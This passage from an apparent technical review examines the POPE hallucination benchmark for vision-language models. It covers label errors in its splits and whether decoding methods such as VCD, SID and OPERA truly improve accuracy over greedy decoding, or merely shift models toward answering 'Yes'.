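| COCO | SEEM | 62.5% | 71.1% | 61.9% | 40.1% |
| A-OKVQA | SEEM | 65.5% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 38.3% |
| GQA | SEEM | 64.3% | 65.0% | 64.2% | 29.5% |

Switching from human to SEEM labels on COCO lowered InstructBLIP's accuracy by 11.8 points. With SEEM labels on all three datasets, its accuracy varies by less than three points and is lowest on COCO. Someone who compared only the published COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA splits might conclude that InstructBLIP hallucinates more outside COCO, but most of the difference also appears on COCO images with SEEM labels.

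Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to SEEM's finer distinctions between objects. SEEM may also overlook objects. If it misses a visible chair, the poll can include a question about a chair with "No" as the supposed answer, and a model's correct "Yes" is counted as a false alarm. That would fit InstructBLIP's results but not MiniGPT-4's, whose false-alarm rate fell by ten points while its hit rate dropped from 83.3% to 64.0%. The two COCO versions also may not use the same 500 images, which makes the comparison imperfect.

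### Errors in the COCO labels

RePOPE, Neuhaus and Hein's re-annotation, is the most detailed check of POPE's labels, but it covers only the COCO split. After two annotators had agreed on every label, Neuhaus and Hein corrected POPE's wrong labels and removed the ambiguous questions. The table below shows the errors by setting.

| Original label | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
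| "Yes", all settings | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No", random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| "No", popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| "No", adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| "No", average | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Most wrong "Yes" labels involve a similar or related object, such as parsley labelled as broccoli, or a mouse and keyboard labelled as a laptop. Wrong "No" labels usually involve an object that is hard to see, such as chairs behind a tennis player or a thin strip of carrot in a salad. Wrong "No" labels are more common in the popular and adversarial settings because frequent objects, and objects that usually appear with others in the picture, are more likely to be somewhere in it. The ambiguous cases often depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

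The uneven error rates affect the score of any method that makes a model say "Yes" more often. In the random setting, about 140 of the 1,500 questions labelled "Yes" are about absent objects, so changing an answer from "No" to "Yes" on one of them raises the score even though the new answer is wrong. Only about five of the 1,500 questions labelled "No" are about visible objects, where the same change lowers the score even though the new answer is right.

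Correcting the labels therefore lowers the accuracy of a model that always answers "Yes" from 50% to 41.8%, and raises the accuracy of one that always answers "No" from 50% to 58.2%. The bias is a little weaker in the adversarial setting, with about 140 questions in the first group and 33 in the second.

Whether a particular method benefits depends on which answers it changes. In VCD's greedy result in the random setting, described earlier, the hit rate rose by 8.3 points and the false-alarm rate by 5.5. That means about 125 more "Yes" answers to questions labelled "Yes" and 83 more to questions labelled "No", for a net gain of 42 answers out of 3,000, or 1.4 points of accuracy. If 21 of the 125 apparent hits were about objects that are not in the image, correcting their labels would cancel the gain, because each would change from a right answer to a wrong one. Those 21 are about a sixth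 of the new hits, and 9.3% of the "Yes" labels in this set are wrong and another 13.8% are ambiguous. Checking whether this happened would require the individual answers.

The corrected labels changed the order of the seventeen models that Neuhaus and Hein tested, here ranked by F1 averaged over the three settings.

| Model | Original F1 | Original rank | Corrected F1 | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
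| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 1 | 91.3% | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 89.9% | 3 | 94.2% | 1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 89.3% | 7 | 89.8% | 16 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 12 | 94.1% | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 87.4% | 14 | 92.9% | 4 |

The models that rose most tended to be those that answer "Yes" less often. In the random setting, PaliGemma2-3B missed 305 objects under the original labels and 102 under the corrected ones, because many of its apparent misses involved objects that were absent or ambiguous. InternVL2.5-26B's false alarms in the same setting rose from 60 to 111, since some of its "Yes" answers had counted as hits only because of wrong labels. False alarms nearly doubled for most models in the random setting, changed little in the popular one and fell slightly in the adversarial one.

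After RePOPE's corrections, the correct answer is yes for only 42% of the remaining questions in the random setting, down from 50%. Neuhaus and Hein warn that this may bias accuracy. Removing ambiguous questions also makes the poll easier, and sixteen of the seventeen models have a higher average F1 than before, so scores are informative only for comparing models or methods on the same set of labels.

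Lin, Niu and colleagues had already published a corrected version of POPE, called POPE-R, in 2024. They found a plate labelled as a bowl and a computer monitor labelled as a TV. They also removed questions that people could not settle, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table. They do not report how many labels they changed. In the random setting, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.8% on POPE to 91.2% on POPE-R, and Gemini-Pro-Vision's rose from 85.2% to 91.0%.

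Lin, Niu and colleagues' own method, in which several copies of a model debate the answer, scored 2.1 points higher than plain GPT-4o on POPE and 3.3 points higher on POPE-R. These figures are hard to check because, for both models and all three methods, the published yes rate on POPE matches the one on POPE-R to two decimal places. That is unlikely if they recalculated the rates after removing questions.

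There appears to be no comparable audit of the A-OKVQA and GQA questions. One would be fairly easy for A-OKVQA, because its validation photographs already have COCO's human labels, which researchers could compare with SEEM's. Visual Genome's annotations would allow a rougher check of GQA. Without these checks, the direction of the bias in those two splits is unknown. If SEEM often overlooks objects, its labels would count correct "Yes" answers as wrong, the opposite of the main error in the COCO split.

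### How much agreement between the splits can establish

POPE's three datasets and three settings produce nine scores, but these are far from independent. Within each dataset, all three settings use the same 1,500 questions about present objects. If a method raises the hit rate on those questions by eight points, it gains four points of accuracy in each setting, minus half of any increase in that setting's false-alarm rate.

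Similar results across the three datasets do provide some new evidence. An effect that appears on all three is unlikely to be an accident of the 500 images chosen from COCO. It is also unlikely to come only from errors in COCO's human labels, because SEEM labelled the other two splits and probably makes different mistakes. This argument is reasonable for a large effect but weaker for a gain of a point or two, which unaudited label errors could produce.

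Agreement across the COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA splits cannot show that an effect holds for other kinds of images or for rarer objects. All three use everyday photographs, largely from the same website, and LLaVA-1.5's training data draws on all three datasets. The splits also share a question format, so a method that only makes a cautious model answer "Yes" more often could improve its scores on all of them without making it better at telling present objects from absent ones.

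Disagreement is also hard to interpret. If a method works on COCO but not on GQA, the cause could be the photographs, SEEM's labels or the choice of absent objects. Running the method on the SEEM-labelled version of COCO would help separate these explanations. If it also failed there, that would suggest the problem is the labels or the questions built from them rather than GQA's images.

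## Poll results on the three splits

Yin and colleagues tested VCD in all nine cells of the poll, using the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5. With greedy decoding, VCD raised accuracy in two cells, both on COCO, and lowered it in the other seven. With sampling, VCD raised average accuracy on all three splits. Much of the disagreement about VCD comes from whether the baseline uses greedy decoding or sampling.

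### VCD with greedy decoding

| Cell | 7B: greedy | 7B: VCD | Change | 13B: greedy | 13B: VCD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 87.1% | 88.6% | +1.5 | 86.7% | 89.2% | +2.5 |
| COCO, popular | 85.8% | 86.2% | +0.4 | 86.0% | 87.3% | +1.3 |
| COCO, adversarial | 83.6% | 81.9% | −1.7 | 84.3% | 83.8% | −0.5 |
| A-OKVQA, random | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 | 88.8% | 87.7% | −1.1 |
| A-OKVQA, popular | 85.2% | 82.6% | −2.6 | 86.7% | 85.5% | −1.2 |
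| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 78.8% | 75.5% | −3.3 | 80.3% | 79.4% | −0.9 |
| GQA, random | 89.4% | 88.0% | −1.4 | 89.5% | 88.1% | −1.4 |
| GQA, popular | 84.0% | 82.5% | −1.5 | 86.4% | 85.7% | −0.7 |
| GQA, adversarial | 80.9% | 78.0% | −2.9 | 82.2% | 81.2% | −1.0 |

With VCD, both models gain and lose in the same combinations of dataset and setting. For the 7B model, the average change is +0.1 points on COCO, −2.6 on A-OKVQA and −1.9 on GQA. The gain in COCO's popular setting is 12 more correct answers out of 3,000. Leng and colleagues published a comparison with greedy decoding only for COCO's random setting, which is also where VCD looks best.

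VCD also loses accuracy in COCO's adversarial setting, so it can fail even when the photographs don't change. Yin and colleagues attribute the pattern to how often the model already answers "Yes". The labels may also contribute, since people labelled the COCO split and SEEM labelled the other two.

Some of the losses look smaller in F1 because it favours "Yes" answers. In GQA's popular setting, the 7B model's accuracy falls by 1.5 points, but its F1 falls only from 84.2% to 83.9%. On A-OKVQA, F1 falls by 1.1 to 1.4 points.

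SID does no better. It raises the 7B model's accuracy by 0.8 points in COCO's random setting, leaves it unchanged in A-OKVQA's, and lowers it by 0.6 to 1.3 points in the other seven combinations of dataset and setting. The 13B model gains 0.5 points in COCO's random setting and loses accuracy in every other combination. Yin and colleagues also ran Qwen-VL on COCO, where VCD raised greedy accuracy in all three settings, by 1.8, 1.5 and 0.5 points. Their greedy results for A-OKVQA and GQA cover only LLaVA-1.5, so they don't show whether Qwen-VL would keep those gains outside COCO.

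### The same cells with sampling

The next table shows the 7B model with sampling. The last column repeats its accuracy with greedy decoding and no VCD.

| Cell | Sampling | Sampling with VCD | Change | Greedy, no VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 83.6% | 87.8% | +4.2 | 87.1% |
| COCO, popular | 82.4% | 85.8% | +3.4 | 85.8% |
| COCO, adversarial | 80.2% | 81.1% | +0.9 | 83.6% |
| A-OKVQA, random | 84.6% | 85.9% | +1.3 | 88.6% |
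| A-OKVQA, popular | 80.3% | 81.3% | +1.0 | 85.2% |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 74.8% | 74.8% | 0.0 | 78.8% |
| GQA, random | 83.8% | 86.6% | +2.8 | 89.4% |
| GQA, popular | 77.3% | 78.7% | +1.4 | 84.0% |
| GQA, adversarial | 75.1% | 76.4% | +1.3 | 80.9% |

VCD gains an average of 2.8 points on COCO, 0.8 on A-OKVQA and 1.8 on GQA. With the 13B model, its average gains are 3.0, 1.9 and 2.2 points, in the same order. With the 7B model, ICD gains an average of 1.7, 1.7 and 1.0 points, and SID gains 1.6, 2.3 and 1.1.

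Switching from sampling to greedy decoding usually helps more than any of these methods. Of the three methods' 27 results with sampling on the 7B model, 25 are lower than those of plain greedy decoding. VCD beats greedy decoding in COCO's random setting and ties with it in COCO's popular setting.

A gain over sampling is therefore the sum of two differences:

$$\text{gain over sampling} = (\text{sampled VCD} - \text{greedy}) + (\text{greedy} - \text{sampling})$$

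In GQA's adversarial setting, sampled VCD is 1.3 points more accurate than regular sampling, so a paper that uses sampling as its baseline reports an improvement. But greedy decoding is 5.8 points more accurate than regular sampling, so a user who already decodes greedily would lose 4.5 points by switching to sampled VCD.

### Why sampling lowers the baseline

Suppose the model gives the correct answer to question $i$ a probability of $q_i$, and "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates. Greedy decoding answers correctly whenever $q_i$ is above 0.5, while sampling does so with probability $q_i$. Over $n$ questions,

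$$\text{greedy accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[q_i > 0.5], \qquad \text{expected sampled accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With four questions and probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, greedy decoding gets 75% right and sampling is expected to get 70%. Sampling gives up some correct answers that the model already favoured and wins back some where it favoured the wrong one. If most of the model's preferred answers are right, as on POPE, it usually loses more than it wins.

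The loss from sampling depends on the model and the questions. In Yin and colleagues' tests, sampling lowers the 7B LLaVA-1.5's score by about 3.5 points on COCO and by 5.6 to 6.7 points on GQA. Qwen-VL loses only 0.8 to 1.7 points on COCO. A method that makes sampling less random, such as the plausibility constraint, can therefore recover more points for some combinations of model and questions than for others. In *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026), all four models compared also score higher on POPE with greedy decoding than with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens.

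Leng and colleagues' supplement shows how strongly the baseline affects the reported gain. They ran LLaVA-1.5 in COCO's random setting with several ways of choosing the next token. Some of these methods change the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes sampling more random. The row for direct sampling comes from their main results.

| Decoding | Without VCD | With VCD | Gain |
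|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the top 50 tokens, temperature 1.5 | 79.3% | 87.0% | +7.7 |
| Sampling from the top 50 tokens | 83.0% | 87.5% | +4.5 |
| Direct sampling | 83.3% | 87.7% | +4.4 |
| Nucleus sampling, 90% of the probability | 84.9% | 87.8% | +2.9 |
| Sampling from the top 50 tokens, temperature 0.7 | 85.2% | 87.9% | +2.8 |
| Greedy | 87.1% | 88.5% | +1.4 |

Accuracy varies across sampling strategies by only 1.5 points with VCD, compared with 7.8 without it. VCD produces gains in every row, which Leng and colleagues take as evidence that it is effective whatever the sampling strategy. But the gain is more than five times as large with the most random baseline as with greedy decoding, because the baseline gets worse and VCD's score hardly changes.

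### The original results for VCD

In their main results, Leng and colleagues compare VCD with direct sampling for three models. The table gives VCD's average gain across the three settings, in points of accuracy and F1.

| Model | COCO: accuracy / F1 | A-OKVQA: accuracy / F1 | GQA: accuracy / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | +3.3 / +4.9 | +1.9 / +3.2 | +2.2 / +3.5 |
| Qwen-VL | +3.0 / +4.3 | +2.2 / +3.2 | +5.0 / +6.7 |
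| InstructBLIP | +3.6 / +3.0 | +3.5 / +2.4 | +4.4 / +3.6 |

On these figures, VCD also helps outside COCO, since accuracy and F1 rise in all 27 combinations of model, dataset and split. All three models gain less on A-OKVQA than on COCO, but Qwen-VL and InstructBLIP gain most on GQA. LLaVA-1.5 gains about as much as Yin and colleagues found with sampling, so the two papers agree when they use the same baseline.

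Higher accuracy does not always mean fewer hallucinations. In GQA's adversarial setting, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose from 75.1% to 76.1% with VCD, but its false-alarm rate, calculated from accuracy and hit rate, also rose, from 29% to 37%. For InstructBLIP in the same setting, the false-alarm rate fell from 43% with sampling to 36% with VCD.

Later papers repeat these numbers, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) reprints the F1 scores, identifies their source, and warns against calling the baseline greedy. *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists accuracies for VCD on GQA that match the 2023 figures for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL to two decimal places. Independent runs with random noise and random sampling are unlikely to match that closely, so these figures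 are probably copies.

Reruns against sampling or "regular" decoding give mixed results, even on COCO. *SDCD* (2026) reports that LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in the random setting is 84.9% with VCD and 82.9% without it. *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (2026) reports gains of 3.9 points in the random setting and 1.9 in the popular one.

Tong, Xia and Zhou (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal LLMs with Layer Contrastive Decoding*, found instead that VCD slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on COCO, from 83.2% to 82.3% in the random setting, from 81.8% to 81.0% in the popular one and from 79.0% to 78.3% in the adversarial one. Their baseline is within 0.1 points of Leng and colleagues' in all three, so the difference must come from VCD's effect. In the random setting, VCD lowered the hit rate from 72.6% to 67.9%, whereas Leng and colleagues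 saw it rise from 72.8% to 83.3%. The two groups may have implemented VCD differently.

### Greedy reruns on LLaVA-1.5

Several groups have since compared decoding methods against greedy decoding on all three splits. *Enhancing Visual Reliance in Text Generation* (Hu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests VCD, ICD, SID and OPERA on LLaVA-1.5 7B, using greedy decoding for everything except OPERA, which needs beam search. *Revisit What You See* (Cho and Kim, 2025) uses greedy decoding for all its methods, including VCD and SID. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) compares VCD and OPERA with a greedy baseline. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three settings, with Yin and colleagues' greedy results for comparison.

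| Source | Split | Greedy | VCD | ICD | SID | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | COCO | 85.5% | 85.6% | – | 85.1% | – |
| | A-OKVQA | 84.2% | 81.6% | – | 83.5% | – |
| | GQA | 84.8% | 82.8% | – | 83.9% | – |
| Hu and colleagues | COCO | 85.5% | 83.6% | 84.2% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| | A-OKVQA | 78.2% | 77.4% | 78.4% | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| | GQA | 76.3% | 75.6% | 76.9% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
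| Cho and Kim | COCO | 84.7% | 82.8% | – | 85.4% | – |
| | A-OKVQA | 77.8% | 76.0% | – | 79.8% | – |
| | GQA | 76.0% | 74.4% | – | 76.0% | – |
| *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* | COCO | 84.8% | 80.9% | – | – | 85.7% |
| | A-OKVQA | 78.2% | 75.2% | – | – | 81.8% |
| | GQA | 76.6% | 73.9% | – | – | 81.1% |

VCD has the most consistent results, scoring below greedy decoding on A-OKVQA and GQA in all four sources and on COCO in three of them. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* also covers InstructBLIP and mPLUG-Owl2, another openly available model. In that paper, VCD is less accurate than greedy decoding in 25 of 27 comparisons (three models with nine cells each). The exceptions are mPLUG-Owl2 in the adversarial settings of A-OKVQA and GQA, where VCD gains 0.6 and 0.3 points.

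The losses in that paper may be larger than VCD alone would cause. The paper sets a temperature of 1 for all experiments, and if its VCD runs used sampling, part of the gap to greedy decoding comes from sampling. Cho and Kim's comparison avoids this problem, and VCD still lowers LLaVA-1.5's accuracy in every cell, by 0.4 to 2.6 points.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, OPERA changes the unmodified model's accuracy by −0.7 points on COCO, +0.1 on A-OKVQA and +0.4 on GQA, and ICD changes it by −1.3, +0.2 and +0.6. The F1 of VCD, ICD and OPERA stays within one point of the unmodified model's on every split. SID raises F1 from 81.1% to 82.9% on A-OKVQA and from 80.1% to 82.3% on GQA.

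### Why the SID results conflict

SID raises accuracy by 2.2 points on A-OKVQA and 3.0 on GQA in Hu and colleagues' tests, but lowers it by 0.7 and 0.9 in Yin and colleagues'. Although both groups report greedy decoding on the 7B LLaVA-1.5 and their baselines match on COCO, those baselines differ by 6.0 points on A-OKVQA and 8.5 on GQA.

In GQA's adversarial setting, the same model without any added method scores 80.9% in Yin and colleagues' tests, 69.4% in *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* and 68.2% in Cho and Kim's. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so chance cannot explain the gap, and something in the setup must differ. The tests may have used different instructions around the question, such as whether to ask for a one-word answer, different software versions or different rules for reading the model's answer.

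The model answers "Yes" much more often in some of these setups than in others. In Yin and colleagues' tests, its yes rate on GQA averages 50%, which is the correct rate. Hu and colleagues' published hit rate and accuracy imply a yes rate of about 67% and a false-alarm rate of about 41%.

SID has opposite effects on the yes rate in the two setups. In Yin and colleagues' tests, it raises the yes rate in GQA's popular setting from 50.8% to 55.0%. In Hu and colleagues' tests, it slightly lowers the average yes rate on GQA. There, the false-alarm rate falls from about 41% to 36%, while the hit rate rises from 93.5% to 94.7%. Unlike many other improvements on the poll, this one includes fewer reports of absent objects.

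The contrastive rule can produce both effects because its adjustment depends on how the reference branch's logits for "Yes" and "No" compare with those of the normal run. In GQA's adversarial setting, Yin and colleagues found that SID's reference branch answered "Yes" to 43.1% of the questions, compared with 54.0% in the normal run. Subtracting that branch's logits therefore tends to favour "Yes". A setup that makes the normal run answer "Yes" more often may also change the reference branch, but confirming this would require the same measurement in Hu and colleagues' setup.

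Cho and Kim's results partly support Hu and colleagues. With a similarly weak baseline, SID gains 1.2, 1.9 and 3.1 points in A-OKVQA's random, popular and adversarial settings. Their GQA results are inconclusive because SID's accuracy, precision and F1 are identical to the greedy scores in all three settings. SID changes many answers on the other splits, so the identical scores look like a copying error or a run in which SID was inactive.

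Hu and colleagues' own baseline is odd too. Their unmodified model has a hit rate of 82.4% on COCO, while VCD, ICD and OPERA all reach 88% to 89%. Cho and Kim's greedy baseline also averages about 88% across the settings, so Hu and colleagues may have run their baseline differently from the other methods. This would not explain away SID's gains, since SID also scores 2.6 points above Cho and Kim's baseline on A-OKVQA and 3.3 points above it on GQA.

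SID thus seems to help LLaVA-1.5 outside COCO when the setup makes the model answer "Yes" too often. But changing the setup helps more. Yin and colleagues' plain greedy baseline scores 84.8% on GQA, 5.5 points above Hu and colleagues' result with SID.

### OPERA and the missing beam-search baseline

OPERA's results conflict in a similar way. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* reports that LLaVA-1.5 gains 0.9 points on COCO, 3.6 on A-OKVQA and 4.5 on GQA with OPERA. For InstructBLIP, the average gains are 0.5 points on COCO and 2.1 on each of the others. If OPERA itself caused these gains, it would work better outside COCO than on it.

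The comparison cannot establish that, because it compares OPERA, run with a beam size of 3, to greedy decoding and does not include plain beam search. In Huang and colleagues' COCO tests, beam search without OPERA's penalty or rollback accounted for most of the improvement over greedy decoding. The same could be true on A-OKVQA and GQA. Hu and colleagues found small changes, which is also evidence against a large general benefit, although they too compared a beam-search method with a greedy baseline.

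*Watch Closely* (2025) is better designed for this purpose. It reports results on all three splits under greedy decoding, beam search and sampling. OPERA appears only under beam search, where plain beam search is the natural baseline.

### Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3

Cho and Kim also tested two models from 2025, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The table shows greedy accuracy averaged over the three settings, with the change in points for VCD and SID.

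| Model | Split | Greedy | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | COCO | 83.5% | +0.4 | +2.6 |
| | A-OKVQA | 84.9% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| | GQA | 84.3% | +0.1 | +0.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | COCO | 90.7% | −1.5 | −1.7 |
| | A-OKVQA | 88.8% | −5.5 | −5.9 |
| | GQA | 88.0% | −4.4 | −3.8 |

For Qwen2.5-VL, VCD makes almost no difference, and SID's gain shrinks by more than half outside COCO. The model rarely reports absent objects but misses many present ones. Its published scores in COCO's random setting imply a hit rate of 68% and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. SID raises these to about 75% and 0.7%, so the gain comes from recognizing more of the labelled objects rather than from hallucinating less. Part of the gain may also come from the wrong "Yes" labels that Neuhaus and Hein found in the COCO split. Without SID, the hit rate in the random setting is already 78% on A-OKVQA and 77% on GQA,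 so SID has fewer misses to correct there. *SDCD* reports a similar imbalance for Qwen2.5-VL, with a precision of 98.4% and a hit rate of 64.5% in COCO's random setting.

InternVL3 has the highest accuracy with greedy decoding of Cho and Kim's three models, and both contrastive methods lower it in every cell. The kind of error they add depends on the split. In A-OKVQA's popular setting, VCD raises the false-alarm rate from about 16% to 28%. In GQA's popular setting, the false-alarm rate stays low but the hit rate falls from about 84% to 74%, so VCD does not push every model towards "Yes" on every split.

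The settings may explain part of the losses. Cho and Kim used the methods' default settings, and where official code did not fit a model, they followed the configuration in the original paper. Leng and colleagues chose VCD's settings while working with older models, and better settings for InternVL3 might reduce its losses. But InternVL3 lost only 1.5 points on COCO with the default settings, so someone who checked them there would have expected much smaller losses on A-OKVQA and GQA than it had.

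### Where papers report the other splits

Many papers give COCO more prominence than A-OKVQA and GQA. Tong and colleagues report their COCO results in the main text and put those for the other two splits in a supplement, saying the conclusion is the same. The main POPE results in *Instruction-Evidence Contrastive Dual-Stream Decoding for Grounded Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) cover only COCO, although the paper credits its method with reducing hallucinations caused by object frequency and co-occurrence.

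COCO results alone would have been a poor basis for judging VCD on some of the other models Tong and colleagues tested. In COCO's random setting, Molmo, another open model, scores 45.7% with sampling and 50.3% with VCD. A model that always answers "No" would score 50%. Molmo's baseline is so low that it may reflect a problem with the prompt or with how the program read the answers, so the 4.6-point gain is weak evidence for VCD on any split.

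Averages can also hide the differences between splits. Cho and Kim's main text averages all nine cells and gives InternVL3 an accuracy of 89.2% with greedy decoding and 85.4% with VCD. Only the appendix shows that the loss is about three times as large on A-OKVQA and GQA as on COCO. Yin and colleagues' main greedy comparison uses COCO, where VCD gains in two of three settings with LLaVA-1.5. VCD loses accuracy in all six cells for A-OKVQA and GQA, but those full results are in the appendix.

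## Control experiments that imitate the gains

With greedy decoding, VCD raises the accuracy of the 7B LLaVA-1.5 in two cells of the poll and lowers it in seven. Yin and colleagues attribute this to how often the model already answers "Yes". On COCO it answers "No" too often, so a push towards "Yes" corrects more answers than it spoils. On A-OKVQA and GQA, the yes rate is already close to 50%, so the same push lowers accuracy. If this explanation is right, a change that favours "Yes" without detecting hallucinations should produce similar gains and losses.

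### Hits and false alarms behind the accuracy

On a balanced poll, accuracy $A$ and yes rate $Y$ are enough to recover the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$. Since $A = (H + 1 - F)/2$ and $Y = (H + F)/2$, adding the two equations removes $F$, and subtracting them removes $H$:

$$H = A + Y - 0.5, \qquad F = Y - A + 0.5$$

In COCO's random setting, the greedy model has an accuracy of 87.1% and a yes rate of 39.2%, which gives a hit rate of 76.3% and a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. VCD raises accuracy to 88.6% and the yes rate to 46.4%, which gives a hit rate of 85.0% and a false-alarm rate of 7.8%. Hits rise by 8.7 points and false alarms by 5.7, so accuracy rises by half the difference, or 1.5 points.

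In GQA's adversarial setting, hits rise by 6.5 points, from 84.8% to 91.3%, but false alarms rise by 12.3 points, from 23.0% to 35.3%, so accuracy falls by 2.9 points. The table gives the same calculation for all nine cells.

| Cell | Yes rate: greedy | Yes rate: VCD | Change in hit rate | Change in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | 39.2% | 46.4% | +8.7 | +5.7 |
| COCO, popular | 40.4% | 48.8% | +8.8 | +8.0 |
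| COCO, adversarial | 42.6% | 53.1% | +8.8 | +12.2 |
| A-OKVQA, random | 45.1% | 52.0% | +5.1 | +8.7 |
| A-OKVQA, popular | 48.5% | 56.2% | +5.1 | +10.3 |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | 54.9% | 63.6% | +5.4 | +12.0 |
| GQA, random | 45.5% | 53.6% | +6.7 | +9.5 |
| GQA, popular | 50.8% | 59.1% | +6.8 | +9.8 |
| GQA, adversarial | 53.9% | 63.3% | +6.5 | +12.3 |

With greedy decoding, the model answers "Yes" to 39% to 43% of questions on COCO and 45% to 55% on A-OKVQA and GQA. VCD raises both hits and false alarms in every cell, so whether it helps or hurts depends on which rises more. Hits rise most on COCO because the model has more misses to recover there. It answers "No" for about 24% of the objects labelled as present on COCO, compared with 16% on A-OKVQA and 15% on GQA. Some of those COCO misses may be correct answers, because that split contains wrong "Yes" labels.

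For the 7B model, VCD gains accuracy only in the two cells where its yes rate stays below 50%. The 13B model fits this pattern less well. VCD moves its yes rate closer to 50% in the random settings of both A-OKVQA (44.1% to 47.8%) and GQA (45.1% to 49.7%), but accuracy falls by 1.1 points on A-OKVQA and 1.4 on GQA. A more balanced yes rate improves accuracy only if more than half of the added "Yes" answers are correct.

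Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates a tendency to say "Yes" from the ability to tell two cases apart. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) applies it to yes/no answers about whether two pictures show the same animal, using

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a negative $c$ means a preference for "Yes". In COCO's random setting, VCD lowers $c$ from 0.66 to 0.19, but $d'$ also falls, from 2.75 to 2.46. In GQA's adversarial setting, $c$ falls from −0.14 to −0.49 while $d'$ barely changes, from 1.77 to 1.74. On this measure, VCD does not improve discrimination even in the cell where accuracy rises. The formula assumes that the evidence for present and absent objects follows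 two normal curves of equal width, so small differences in $d'$ mean little.

The shift usually favours "Yes" because the reference branch leans towards "No". In VCD, this branch is the noisy run, and the noise mostly makes the model miss objects that are present rather than report absent ones. The accuracies and yes rates that Yin and colleagues report imply hit rates for the noisy run of 54.9% in COCO's random setting and 62.8% in GQA's adversarial one, much lower than those of the normal run. The implied false-alarm rates, 1.5% and 19.8%, are slightly lower than the normal run's.

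In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a picture. As noise in the picture increased, its answer fell to three, two and then none, but VCD still returned four. Their figures for SID's reference branch are less reliable. They report 79.0% accuracy and a 23.6% yes rate in COCO's random setting, but a yes rate that low limits accuracy on a balanced poll to 73.6%.

### A prompt and a rule for near-ties

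Yin and colleagues built two imitations of contrastive decoding that have no reference branch. The first adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The second changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" differ by less than a threshold $\tau$.

If "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates, the near-tie rule just lowers the probability needed for a "Yes" from 50% to $(1-\tau)/2$. With $\tau = 0.4$, for example, the model would answer "Yes" whenever the probability of "Yes" was above 30%. The table shows the results for the 7B model, with changes in accuracy relative to greedy decoding.

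| Cell | "Yes" prompt: accuracy | "Yes" prompt: yes rate | Near-tie rule: accuracy | Near-tie rule: yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, random | +0.5 | 40.2% | +2.5 | 44.2% |
| COCO, popular | +0.4 | 41.6% | +1.5 | 46.5% |
| COCO, adversarial | +0.1 | 44.0% | 0.0 | 50.1% |
| A-OKVQA, random | +0.4 | 45.9% | +0.4 | 51.3% |
| A-OKVQA, popular | −0.4 | 50.1% | −2.6 | 57.7% |
| A-OKVQA, adversarial | −0.5 | 56.6% | −3.8 | 65.3% |
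| GQA, random | 0.0 | 47.0% | 0.0 | 52.9% |
| GQA, popular | −0.8 | 53.1% | −4.2 | 62.5% |
| GQA, adversarial | −0.4 | 55.9% | −4.5 | 65.9% |

Like VCD, the near-tie rule raises average scores on COCO and lowers them on A-OKVQA and GQA. It beats VCD in all three COCO settings, with an average gain of 1.3 points compared with VCD's 0.1. It loses an average of 2.0 points on A-OKVQA and 2.9 on GQA, while VCD loses 2.6 and 1.9 respectively. On Qwen-VL, the rule also beats VCD in all three COCO settings.

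The prompt is a weak control for the 7B model because it raises the yes rate by only one or two points. It affects the 13B model more, raising the yes rate on COCO by 7 to 10 points. Accuracy there changes by +3.5, +2.4 and +0.2 points in the random, popular and adversarial settings, compared with +2.5, +1.3 and −0.5 for VCD. On A-OKVQA, the prompt lowers the 13B model's accuracy by 0.1, 3.1 and 5.6 points. The 13B results for GQA are hard to use because the published accuracies and yes rates imply three different hit rates for the same questions about present objects.

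These controls show that a method can match VCD's accuracy on COCO without detecting hallucinations. They do not show that VCD works the same way, since two methods can reach the same score by changing different answers. Showing that it does would require comparing the methods' answers question by question, or separating the average shift from its variation between questions.

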